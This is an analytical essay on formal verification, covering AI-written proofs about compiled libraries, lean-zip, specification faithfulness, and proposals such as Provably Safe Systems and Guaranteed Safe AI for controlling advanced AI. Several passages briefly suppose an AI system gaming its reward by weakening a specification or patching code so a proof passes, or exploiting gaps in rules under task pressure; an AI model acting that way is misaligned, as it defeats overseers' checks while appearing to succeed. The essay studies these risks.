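Rocq checks the proof against a mathematical model of the computer, so anyone relying on the result also has to trust the model. Anthropic and Theorem modelled a RISC-V processor (an open design for computer chips), the behaviour of the Linux operating system and a fixed amount of memory. The proofs concern the compiled machine code, which is longer and harder to reason about than the source code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar project for a different kind of processor and explains why the extra difficulty is accepted, which is that a proof about machine code does not rely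 on the compiler to translate the source code correctly.

It takes less work to translate the program into the proof assistant's own language and prove things about the translation. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents do this for CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. The agents rewrote its functions in Lean line by line and tested each copy against CPython on tens of thousands of inputs. A second agent then reviewed the work. 
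About 16% of CPython, or 4,071 functions, has been accepted, and the work has led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for crashes or corrupted memory. The method is useful for finding bugs, but the theorems are about the copies. If a copy differs from the original on an untested input, a theorem about the copy may be false of the original.

### The cost compared with seL4

The standard example of how much work such proofs used to take is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). Kleppmann recounts that it had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and that proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. That is 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of code.

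Claude's proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). That is about 750,000 lines for each entry point, nearly four times the length of the whole seL4 proof. Writing 180 million lines at the seL4 team's pace would take 18,000 person-years, and Anthropic took a few weeks. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the project at a billion lines of Rocq, but the two figures presumably measure different things.

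The number of lines exaggerates the progress in either case. Nobody has to read Claude's proofs, so they don't need to be short, and machine code takes more steps to reason about than C. The theorems are also weaker. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does everything its specification requires, whereas a library proved never to crash may still return wrong results. So Claude did not do the work of seL4 hundreds of times over. But someone can now get a useful theorem about an existing library without first finding a team of specialists and several years of funding.

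Proofs can also establish a stronger property. In November 2026 Google DeepMind published proofs about libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts messages in the Signal app. They show, among other things, that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. AI agents wrote the proofs in about 6.5 million lines of Lean (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). The work took four weeks, according to a news report on the project (Schock, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*).

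| Project | What the proofs are about | What they establish | Lines of formal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 lines of C | The kernel meets its full specification | 200,000 |
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 compiled test programs | The program exits without crashing on inputs under 64 MB | 180 million |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | A compiled test program for Signal | Secrecy and authentication of messages | 6.5 million |
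| Andrews and Zhang | Lean copies of 4,071 Python functions | Separate statements about each function | 613,318 |

People still have to read the part that everything else depends on. For the Signal proofs, that part is about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules, which is only 0.4% of the total but three times as long as the C code of seL4.

### Why the proofs do not contradict the theorems

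Each proof about an entry point includes a proof of halting, since it must show that the program exits. Claude has therefore proved that 239 programs halt on every input under 64 MB. This is consistent with Turing's theorem, which rules out only a procedure that correctly decides halting for all programs. Showing that the loop in the example above runs at most 255 times doesn't require such a procedure.

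The limits on input and memory also matter for the theory. With both limits in place, every true no-crash statement has a proof that simply works through all the cases, though it is far too long to write down. Incompleteness therefore takes a milder form here, in which some safe programs have only very long proofs. We can build one:

```
trap(input):
    if input is a valid Rocq proof that trap never
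       crashes on inputs under 64 MB:
        crash
    exit
```

Suppose that trap has enough memory to check any proof under 64 MB. If a Rocq proof under that size showed that trap never crashes, someone could give it to trap as input and trap would crash, making the proved statement false. Everyone in this field assumes that Rocq proves only true statements, so no such proof exists. It follows that trap never crashes, and that every Rocq proof of this fact is at least 64 MB long. Claude could not certify trap with a short proof, even though this argument for its safety is only a few sentences long.

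No image decoder contains anything like trap. Programmers write loops meant to end and checks meant to keep indices in range, and writing the proofs mostly means working out what they intended. The argument that i ≤ n < size works for files of any length, so the 64 MB limit isn't what makes the proofs possible.

### What a failed search means

Anthropic published specifications for some targets that it could not prove, so the figure of 239 counts successes and is not a success rate. Each unproven target may crash on some input, or it may be safe and Claude did not find the proof.

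Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem shows that an attempted proof can fail because AI agents coordinate poorly, even when the statement is true. Mathematicians proved the theorem, which is about whole numbers, in the 1990s. Anthropic reports that several of Claude's initial attempts at a computer-checked proof failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a Columbia University platform that maps which statements depend on which others and helps agents decide what to prove next.

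As provers improve over a few years, their failure to certify a program can go from weak evidence of a fault to strong evidence. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 out of 100 programs are faulty and a prover certifies 80% of the good ones. It fails to certify the 10 faulty programs and 18 good ones, so about a third of its failures point to a real fault. If the prover improves and certifies 98% of the good programs, it fails on fewer than two of them, and about 85% of its failures point to a real fault.

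One can also try to prove that a program is flawed. For crashes this is easy once somebody has the right input, because running the program on it shows the crash. A developer can therefore run a fuzzer and a prover side by side and stop when either succeeds. A proof of insecurity is more useful for security properties like Signal's, where a violation may be an elaborate attack rather than a single bad file. Schock reports that the DeepMind team put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code, and that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure.

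This is encouraging, but there were only two cases, and the team knew in advance that both copies were faulty. Both searches may also fail on a program, in which case its developers learn nothing from them.

### Patching until the proof succeeds

The third way to deal with a failed search is to change the program. In the read_record example, the patch fixed a real bug. But if every caller of read_record already ensures that n < size, the original code was safe and the extra line has no effect. The line still makes the proof much easier, because the prover no longer has to examine every caller. A patch that a prover needed is therefore evidence of a bug only if someone can produce an input that crashes the old version.

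Either way, the developer has adapted the program to the certifier. Rust programmers do the same when they rewrite a harmless function that the borrow checker rejects, and Melo and colleagues similarly propose building AI only from parts with proved properties. Here, though, nobody has to define the restricted class in advance. It consists of the programs for which the developers and the prover have found a proof, and it grows one program at a time. Incompleteness therefore does little harm here. A certifier can miss infinitely many safe programs and still be useful if a small edit usually turns a missed program into one that it accepts.

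A proof about a patched library doesn't protect people who use the original, so the maintainers have to accept the patch and users have to install it. Anthropic's published materials include the proofs for targets that needed no changes. Releasing the other proofs immediately could show attackers where the old versions are vulnerable, although this may not be why the company made that selection. Since the proofs are about machine code, a new version of the library or even of the compiler can require a new proof, which would have been a serious objection when a proof took years.

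Somebody also has to review the patches, because the agent is allowed to change the program and could prevent crashes by making a decoder reject every image. The entry point and the specification have to stay fixed while the agent works, and ordinary tests can show whether the library still functions correctly.

Some code can be verified without patching. Chaudhuri and colleagues stress that their proofs are about Signal's unmodified code, although Signal's developers had security in mind from the start, which presumably made the code easier to verify than an average library.

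### What the guarantees leave out

The proofs apply to one processor design. Most phones have ARM chips and most servers have x86 chips, and compiling the same library for them produces different machine code. This limit is likely to matter less over time. Chaudhuri and colleagues worked with a model of ARM's 64-bit instructions. Leip announced a proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux. He describes x86 as notably harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used.

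The programs are also single-threaded, meaning that they do one thing at a time. With several threads, the result can depend on the order in which their steps run, and a proof has to hold for every possible order. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. The programs are static binaries too, so all the code they use is in one file. A proof about a program that loads other code while it runs would need a further assumption about that code.

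A more important restriction is that the proofs cover entry points, about two per library, and not whole libraries. A library may contain hundreds of functions that neither entry point calls. An application may also call the same functions in a different order or with different settings. EconoTimes therefore notes that the result does not prove the libraries free of other bugs. The Signal proofs have a similar restriction. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that they cover a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of libsignal.

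None of these restrictions comes from computability theory, and more work could extend the proofs to other chips, several threads or more functions. But a reader who sees only the words "formally verified" will easily assume that the proofs already cover all this. Keles, who is very optimistic about formal verification, complains that people use the phrase for many different things and that hearing it gives him little confidence in a system. Even within these limits, never crashing is a modest requirement for a library.

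### From libraries to trained models

Someone could already apply the same method to a language model, but the result would be nearly irrelevant to AI safety. The software that runs a model is an ordinary program that reads a file of weights and multiplies large tables of numbers. Claude could try to prove that this program never crashes, whatever numbers the file contains. Such a proof would hold equally for a helpful model and a dangerous one, because the difference between them is in the weights.

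A proof about the weights would lack most of what made the libraries tractable. In read_record, a programmer chose the variable n for a purpose, and one comparison was enough to rule out the bad inputs. Training produces weights that nobody chose individually. When a proof about them stalls, there may be no identifiable place to make a repair, and changing a few weights can affect the answers to unrelated questions. Retraining produces a different network, which may be no easier to verify.

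The specification is also harder to find, because nobody has a definition of a harmful answer as precise as "the program never reads outside its memory." That property means the same thing for an image decoder and a spreadsheet, so Anthropic and Theorem could reuse the conditions in existing tests.

The project is more relevant to the software around a model, such as the barrier that keeps an agent's code from performing a forbidden act. People write such a barrier themselves and can read and patch it. Proving that the barrier works looks affordable now, but did not when seL4 was the main precedent. However, a real barrier would probably have to handle several processes at once, and Anthropic and Theorem's proofs cover only single-threaded programs.

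## A verified compression library and what its specification left out

The proofs for the 123 libraries used a requirement that suits almost any program, because hardly anyone wants software to crash. Most of what people want from software is specific to one program, and somebody has to write it down before verification can start. A verifier only compares a program with a requirement, so without one, nothing counts as an error. A program that empties a folder is correct if the user wanted a clean-up tool, but the same code would be disastrous for a user who wanted a backup.

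### Sorting a list

A good small example comes from Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*. Suppose we want a program that sorts lists, and we write the specification "the output is in increasing order". This program satisfies it:

```
sort(list):
    return an empty list
```

A program that always returns an empty list provably meets, on every input, a specification that only requires the output to be in order, because an empty list has no items in the wrong order. Even a checker that could solve the halting problem would accept it.

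We can repair the specification by also requiring that each item occur equally often in the input and the output. If we required only that every item in the input be in the output, and vice versa, a program could turn 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2. With the repair, exactly one output satisfies the specification for a list of numbers, but there may still be several for a list of customers sorted by surname, because two people called Smith can come out in either order.

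The specification also sets no time limit, so a program could meet it by trying every possible order of the items until it finds the sorted one. For 20 items there are about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 77 years. We notice these gaps only because we already know what sorting is for.

### What Claude proved about lean-zip

zlib is a C library that compresses data in a huge number of programs. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the non-profit that develops Lean, had Claude convert it to Lean with very little guidance. The result is called lean-zip. Lean's chief architect describes the work in a blog post (de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*). Claude first wrote a readable version of the compression format and ran it on zlib's existing tests, which it passed. Claude then stated and proved theorems about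 it. The main one is that, for every compression level and all data smaller than 1 GB,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The size limit is a by-product of how Claude built the proof, and de Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it. Lean (2026) presented a later version in June, in which whoever calls the program sets a maximum output size and the theorem holds for all data up to that size.

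This theorem is useful because losing data is the worst thing a compression program can do. But it would also hold if compress and decompress both returned their input unchanged, even though nothing would get smaller and no other software could open the result. The theorem also covers only data that came out of compress, so it doesn't establish what decompress does with a file that other software produced or an attacker wrote by hand. The tests check some of what the theorem leaves out, but only on specific examples.

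### 105 million attempts to break it

In April 2026, a blogger used another Claude agent to look for bugs in lean-zip and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me). The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent would give up early if it knew the code was verified. The agent then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code but did find two other bugs.

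One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. An archive's header lists the compressed size of each file, and the parser requested that much memory without checking it against the actual size of the archive. A 156-byte archive with a listed size of several exabytes therefore made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard unzip program checks the sizes first and handles such a file without trouble.

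The other bug was more serious. It was in the runtime, which manages memory for Lean programs while they run, and it affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. A 64-bit computer counts up to 2^64 − 1 and then starts again from 0, so if a header gives n as 2^64 − 1, the sum comes out as 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read up to n bytes into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory.

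Both bugs were outside the proof. One was in the archive parser, which had no specification, and nobody had proved anything about it. The other was in the runtime, which was trusted software, so the theorem describes the running program only if the runtime executes it faithfully. No proved statement turned out to be false, although the blog post's title suggests that one did. The fuzzers weren't testing the main theorem, because they didn't check whether data came back changed. They looked for crashes and memory errors and found none in the core code, probably more because of the protections built into the Lean language than because of the theorem, which is also how Claude explained it.

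Lean (2026) released a fix on 14 April. The faulty request now produces an out-of-memory error, and similar miscalculations elsewhere will make a program crash before it can overwrite anything. A crash is acceptable under a specification that only forbids overwriting other data, but not under the one Anthropic and Theorem used for their libraries.

kirancodes.me compares the result with a 2011 study of CompCert, a verified C compiler. Testers found bugs in its unverified front end and none in its verified optimisation steps. Two cases are not many, but in both of them the failures came where the specification stopped, as we would expect if the dependence on outside specifications matters in practice.

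Proofs can close both gaps in lean-zip. Someone could prove that the parser never requests more bytes than the archive contains, but they would first have to think of including the parser in the specification. A proof about the compiled program, like those for the 123 libraries, would also cover the runtime.

### Where the chain of specifications ends

One way to get a trustworthy specification is to write a second program. A slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one, and de Moura recommends that people write the slow one together with an AI and leave the fast one and the proof to the AI. Then the slow program needs checking. For a compression library, the chain of comparisons might look like this:

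1. A proof shows that the fast program gives the same results as the slow one.
2. Another proof shows that the slow program follows a formal description of Deflate, the compression format that zlib uses.
3. Somebody compares the formal description with RFC 1951, the document that defines Deflate in English.
4. Somebody asks whether RFC 1951 describes what people want from a compression format.

The last two steps cannot be proofs, because a proof needs a formal statement on both sides. Senjak (2018) faced this limit in a doctoral thesis on Deflate. Eight years before lean-zip, the thesis proved in Coq (now called Rocq) that its decompression program reverses its compression program. But Senjak described the main contribution as a "well-tested formalization of the standard", since testing was the best evidence available that the formal version matched the English one. A more careful formal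 description would not have solved the problem, because somebody would still have had to compare it with the English.

According to Lean's manual, the mark beside a proved theorem is meaningful only if the formal statement matches its intended informal meaning. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the danger of a mismatch "specification risk" and leave the human responsible for it.

People can usefully compare a specification with what they intended even without a proof. They can try it on examples or check that it implies properties they expect, such as that sorting a list leaves its length unchanged. They can also look for a useless program that satisfies it, such as a sorting program that always returns an empty list. Two teams can write specifications separately and use a prover to check whether they are equivalent. If they differ, at least one team has made a mistake, but both teams may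 have misunderstood the requirement in the same way even if the specifications are equivalent.

### When AI drafts the specification

Kleppmann expects AI agents to help with this step too, by translating between ordinary and formal language. He thinks the risk of losing subtleties in translation is manageable. Recent studies give some idea of how large that risk is.

Someone who asks an AI to specify an existing program usually doesn't know whether the program is correct. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, recreated this situation with 1,403 C programs from programming contests, 903 of which gave wrong answers. They gave three language models each program and its task description and asked for a formal specification. A wrong program should fail verification against a faithful specification.

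Only 24–26% of the wrong programs got a well-formed specification that the researchers' automatic test classified as faithful. In most other cases, the specification was malformed, the program failed for the wrong reason, or the test was inconclusive. These failures waste time, but they don't lead anyone to trust a bad program. The dangerous result is a wrong program passing, which happened for 4% of the wrong programs with GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, and for 8% and 9% with the other two.

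More than half of these dangerous specifications had copied the program's mistake. This can easily happen. For example, one contest task asks for the number of cells in a diamond of size n, and a correct program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given the code without the task description, GPT-5.5 wrote the specification "the result equals 2n(n − 1) + 1", and the verifier accepted it at once. If the programmer had typed a plus sign instead of the minus, a specification written this way would have contained the plus sign too, and the verifier would still have accepted it.

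Correct programs also passed verification more often when the models did not have the task description. GPT-5.5's specifications led to a complete proof for 36.6% of the correct programs when the model had only the code, and for 25.2% when it also had the task description. A developer who picks a method by how often verification succeeds would therefore leave the task description out.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a careful user today. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning mode, and their automatic test agreed only moderately with human judgement. The test left 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications unclassified, some of which may have been good.

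*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) also found that most errors are of the harmless kind. VeriFast is a verifier that requires users to annotate their programs in detail. Of 1,652 errors in AI-written annotations, 23% stopped the annotations from compiling, 71% were practical errors, mostly annotations that gave the verifier too little information, and only 6% were logical errors.

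An AI can also check specifications that another AI has drafted. Amster and colleagues built a test set of 3,234 pairs, each with a requirement in English and a formal version that may or may not match it. In one mismatched pair, the requirement is to remove the first element of a list, but the formal version removes the last. All 182 mismatched pairs in the language Dafny come with programs that pass verification.

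A model given both versions correctly judged whether they matched 80–84% of the time, averaged over matching and mismatched pairs. Amster and colleagues suspected that reading "remove the first element" first biases a model toward finding the same meaning in the formal text. In their method, one model therefore translates the formal version back into English without seeing the requirement, and another compares the two English texts. In the example above, the translation was "all elements except the last one", which makes the error easy to spot. This method raised accuracy to 88–93%. A stronger model reached 91–95% without the translation step, so that step may soon be unnecessary.

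An error rate of 5–10% is low enough to help catch mistakes but far too high to replace human review of anything critical. The formal texts in the test set were also short, unlike the specifications behind the Signal proofs. Most of the mismatches were deliberate alterations, so the scores measure how well models detect errors, not how often real specifications contain them. For an estimate of that frequency, Amster and colleagues cite a manual review of a benchmark for AI-written verified code, which found that about a tenth of the specifications were too weak and another sixth were badly translated from the original task.

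*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reported that models could write verified programs for 82.2% of the benchmark's Dafny specifications. Some of those programs presumably did the wrong thing despite being verified, because their specifications mistranslated the requirements. Provers have improved a great deal since then, but a better prover doesn't correct a mistranslated requirement.

Letting one AI system write both the program and the specification, and rewarding it when the proof succeeds, is even riskier because the easiest way to earn the reward is to weaken the specification. Amster and colleagues describe one system, AlphaVerus, that guards against this by trying to write a trivial program that satisfies the specification, which would show that the specification is too weak.

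### "Do not harm people"

A sorting specification is easy to complete because people agree on what a sorted list is. The 2021 containment proof assumes a harm function that nobody knows how to write. *What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) argues that writing one is mathematically impossible.

The argument uses two quantities from information theory. Let O be the true classification of situations into harmful and harmless, and let S be a specification. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain we are about O before we consult the specification. If half of all situations are harmful, it is 1 bit per situation, the information in one yes-or-no answer. The mutual information I(O; S) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. It can never exceed H(O), and it equals H(O) exactly when the specification settles every case. Young's theorem is that it is always smaller:

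I(O; S) < H(O)

The proof is by contradiction. If the two quantities were equal, S would determine O completely. But harm is external to the specification, so O contains information that is not in S.

Whether the theorem is true depends on what "external" means. If it means that the truth exists independently of the specification, the theorem is false. A user's idea of a sorted list of numbers exists independently of any specification, yet the specification "in order, with each item appearing as often as in the input" classifies every output correctly. If "external" means that O contains information missing from S, the theorem is true, but only because it assumes what it sets out to prove. The question is whether some specification could capture harm completely, and information theory doesn't answer it.

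Young also concludes that "near-complete" specifications are impossible. Even if the inequality is true, it doesn't support this conclusion, because it would still hold if a specification captured 99.9% of the information.

The paper proposes the ratio I(O; S)/H(O) as a measure of safety, with higher values for better aligned systems. But mutual information measures whether one classification can be worked out from the other, not whether they agree. A specification that labels every harmful situation safe and every safe one harmful would get a perfect score of 1.

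The better part of the paper is about ambiguity. Some people count only physical injury as harm, while others include emotional distress or financial loss. Young gives the example of a medical system that must minimise harm when it can treat either one severely injured patient or five with moderate injuries. Treating the one minimises the worst individual harm, while treating the five may minimise the total. Even perfect predictions of every patient's outcome would not settle which goal the system should pursue.

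Young suggests measuring H(O) by how much people disagree about such cases. But a set of situations has an entropy of 1 bit if everybody agrees on which half are harmful, and a specification could then capture all of it. A single situation that divides people evenly also has an entropy of 1 bit, but no specification can match everyone's answer. Someone has to decide whose answer counts, and more information won't settle that. De Moura similarly asks who decides what "correct" means for a medical device or a voting system.

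So the theorem fails, but defining harm is still difficult. After more than two thousand years of medical ethics, doctors have no complete definition of harm, and they still debate when an amputation or a course of chemotherapy does more harm than good. People also come to recognise harms that earlier rules left out, so we have good reason to expect that any list written today will have gaps.

### Requirements narrow enough to write down

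Doctors nevertheless follow many precise rules, such as not giving penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy to it. Hospital software can enforce that rule without a definition of harm. Young accepts that medicine works with imperfect definitions, but objects that AI systems act faster, on a larger scale and in every domain. Those differences are a reason to expect more gaps, but the penicillin rule is still just as useful. Young also accepts that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones.

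A software example shows how much a narrow requirement can achieve. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) presents a decompressor written in Lean for Zstandard, a newer compression format. The decompressor uses a table of numbered states. At each step it reads a few bits, adds them to a base number stored in the table, and moves to the state with that number. In a table with states 0 to 15, an entry with base number 12 that reads two bits leads to one of the states 12 to 15. If the base number were 14, the program could try to move to state 17, which doesn't exist.

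The author wanted a proof that the code which builds the table never makes such a mistake. The specification has four parts:

- The table has the right size.
- Each symbol gets the right number of states.
- Every step leads to a state that exists.
- For each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

Several AI models could prove all this in about 20 minutes, after some changes to the code. A fast decompressor relies on these four facts at every step, and in most languages they would appear only in a comment, if at all. However, the theorem doesn't show that the decompressor returns the right data.

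A false statement in such a list is also easier to find than a flaw in a definition of harm, because each part is specific enough to test on an example. But everything outside the list remains unprotected, like lean-zip's archive parser. An attacker will look there first, and so might an AI system under pressure to complete a task that the rules make difficult.

The table is inside the program, and the allergy is on record. But whether an action will injure somebody usually depends on events outside the computer, so a proof about injury also needs a formal description of those events, called a world model, which can be wrong.

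## Proposals to run only AI systems that carry a proof

A sound certifier must miss some safe programs. One response is to accept this and run only programs that come with a proof of safety. Several prominent AI researchers want to apply this rule to advanced AI, and computability theory doesn't rule it out, because it doesn't require a universal checker. The rule blocks dangerous programs, along with safe programs that have no proof or whose proof nobody has found.

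### How code can carry a proof

The rule builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in his 1998 doctoral thesis. A host computer publishes a specification, and a stranger sends it a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The host runs the program only if the proof is valid. Finding the proof is hard and is left to the stranger, while the host needs only a small proof checker.

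For example, a host might lend visiting programs an array with positions 0 to 99 and forbid them to write anywhere else. A visitor sends this:

```
store(i, v):
    if i ≥ 0 and i ≤ 99:
        buffer[i] := v
```

The host works out from the code what the proof must establish, namely that i lies between 0 and 99 whenever the program reaches the last line. The proof takes one step because the previous line checks this. If an attacker deletes the check in transit, the host derives a different statement from the altered code, that i always lies between 0 and 99. This is false, so the old proof can't establish it and the host rejects the program. The host must trust the kernel, the routine that derives the statement, and the specification, but not the stranger or the network.

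*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes to build AI safety on this difference between finding and checking a proof. A 300-line Python program can check any proof in Metamath, a formal system that covers ordinary mathematics, in time proportional to the proof's length. Finding a proof is much harder. A blind search for an 80-bit proof may have to try all 2^80 possible texts, or about 10^24. Correctly guessing a statement halfway through the proof reduces this to two searches of 2^40 texts each, about 2 trillion in total. Tegmark and Omohundro expect language models to be good at such guesses, because programmers usually have an informal argument for why each part of their code works.

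### Tegmark and Omohundro's plan

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, an AI researcher, would extend the rule to hardware. Chips would run code only if it came with a proof that it meets an agreed standard, and drones, chip factories and DNA synthesis machines would require proofs before acting. They describe terrorists who use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Under their plan, the design software, the chips, the synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety, and blocking any one of them could stop the attack.

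They divide the production of proof-carrying code into four steps:

1. Discover the algorithms and knowledge that the task requires.
2. Write the specification.
3. Write code that meets the specification.
4. Prove that the code meets it.

Tegmark and Omohundro would have AI do most of the work, but they want people to keep control of step 2, with AI helping those people include every property they want. In 2023 they considered steps 3 and 4 the hard ones. Proofs have since become so much easier to produce that for many programs, writing the specification is now harder.

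Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with requirements that are easy to state, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Even these requirements leave gaps. They recount that for 15 years the code protecting US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was eight zeros. A launch system with that code could have carried a proof that it accepted only the correct code, even though it was easy to guess.

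Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that most of the code people deploy will not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Networks would help discover algorithms, and a language model would then write those algorithms as ordinary code. Or another AI would extract them from the trained weights using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, because they think networks are special in how well they learn. Training can improve weights through small adjustments, but a search through all possible Python programs has no gradual path to follow. Once training has found a good algorithm, they argue, other software can run it just as efficiently.

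This argument assumes that there is a readable algorithm to extract. We can already rewrite any network as ordinary code, one multiplication at a time, but the resulting program has billions of unexplained constants and is no easier to verify. To be useful, a translation must reveal structure that we can use in a proof. Physicists have found such structure in the motion of falling objects, but nobody knows whether it exists for answering arbitrary questions in English. Three years after the proposal, the most capable AI systems are still neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves worry that an AI might need human-level intelligence to turn all its own knowledge into code, in which case the method could arrive too late.

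### What a missing proof implies

Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only guaranteed way to control highly capable AI. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, under which every statement true in all models has a proof. Because even the largest computers have finitely many states, the two conclude that any safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a powerful hostile AI may find a way to do so.

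The theorem concerns statements in first-order logic. A model here is any mathematical structure in which the axioms are true. If the axioms don't prove that a machine is safe, the machine is unsafe in at least one such structure. This is a danger in practice only if that structure describes the real machine.

If a finite machine is safe, and its starting states, possible inputs and rules are all in the axioms, then a list of every state it can reach is a proof of its safety. But the list may be far too long to write down, and there may be no shorter proof. The program *trap*, which crashes if it receives a short proof of its own safety, is safe but has no short proof. The same problem probably affects neural networks. If every safe ReLU network had a proof of moderate length that a program could check quickly, then NP would equal coNP, and most researchers believe they differ. So a finite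 machine may be safe even though nobody can find a proof.

For programs with unlimited memory, the conclusion is false. Program d, which waits forever for its own certificate, is safe even though its certifier's axioms cannot prove that it is. The completeness theorem still applies, so the axioms hold in some structure where d commits the forbidden act. But that structure has extra time steps that come after all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, ..., and d commits the act at one of them. No real run reaches those steps, so even the most intelligent attacker has nothing to exploit.

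A proof can also be missing because the axioms leave out part of the surroundings. If they describe a door's lock but not its hinges, nobody can prove that the door stays shut, because the axioms don't rule out paper hinges. The real hinges may be steel and the door secure. An engineer can add an axiom about the hinges, but it could be wrong.

The completeness theorem therefore doesn't show that unproved systems are unsafe. Refusing to run them doesn't depend on that claim, since the policy requires only that the kernel never accept a false proof. Tegmark and Omohundro have a better argument. They accept that infrastructure could be safe without anyone checking a proof, but people would then have to rely on evidence and beliefs that a clever adversary can manipulate, and a checked proof is much harder to fake.

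### World models in Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a broader version. The team included Tegmark and Omohundro as well as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their design has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
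- A verifier provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

A proof needs a world model to cover outcomes, such as whether a car hits somebody, rather than only outputs, such as the speed command the car's software sends.

The AI system may remain a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier can check its outputs before they take effect. The guarantee may also be probabilistic. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom. At level 9, the verifier puts an upper bound on the probability of failure, and that bound is certain to be correct according to the world model. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read. World models have their own scale, which starts with no world model and rises through black-box simulators, models that experts have audited, and descriptions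 derived from the laws of physics. At the top, the system needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world.

People are hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person in the world model and requiring the AI system to be safe under all of them. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 2 seconds and 10 metres to stop. In the world model, pedestrians can move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, so they cover at most 6 metres in that time. If the car always starts braking before anyone comes within 16 metres, it will stop before it reaches them, whatever they decide to do.

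### What it costs to refuse everything unproved

The rule has three different costs, and the car illustrates each of them.

Requiring a proof of safety can keep useful systems from running. A self-driving car must brake for everyone standing on the pavement if its world model assumes that any of them might step into the road, so it cannot drive down a busy street at 10 metres per second. At 3 metres per second, it needs a gap of only 2.7 metres and could creep along. Human drivers go faster on such streets every day, nearly always without hitting anyone. The car's limit comes from its cautious world model, not from undecidability. Undecidability does leave some safe programs without a certificate, but developers can often certify a guarded version instead.

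**Proofs that take too long.** The argument about 16 metres is three lines of arithmetic, but the car receives camera images rather than distances, and a neural network has to find the people in them. A proof about the whole car would have to cover every image that might contain a pedestrian, which is far beyond current tools even if somebody could define that set of images. Better provers and networks designed for verification would make such proofs easier. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before the period ends, because a short period is easier to reason about. They expect each system to take less work once developers can reuse specifications and methods.

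**A guarantee can rest on false assumptions about the world.** On ice, the car may brake at only 1 metre per second squared and need 50 metres to stop. A child may run out from behind a van 5 metres ahead. The proof is still valid in these cases, but the car may hit someone. The other two problems keep a system switched off, whereas a wrong world model lets a dangerous system run with a certificate, and better provers don't help with this.

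Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the risk. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will in fact be safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. For this formula to guarantee 99% safety over that hour, ε must be below about one in 3.6 million. Establishing such a figure for city traffic would probably require driving a great deal and recording what happens, so the proof would depend on the kind of test evidence it was supposed to improve on.

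Developers can reduce the risk from a wrong world model by making more cautious assumptions, which rule out more behaviour. If the model assumes that pedestrians can run at up to 10 metres per second, it accounts for sprinters, but the car has to brake at 30 metres instead of 16. Proofs about pure software also depend on assumptions about the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

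### Dickson's objections and the replies

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, names two critiques as the most substantive, one by Andrew Dickson and one by Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson's 2024 essay mainly argues that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to prove that the design of the Mars rover Perseverance's landing system was free of certain errors, but this did not prove that the rover would land. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk.

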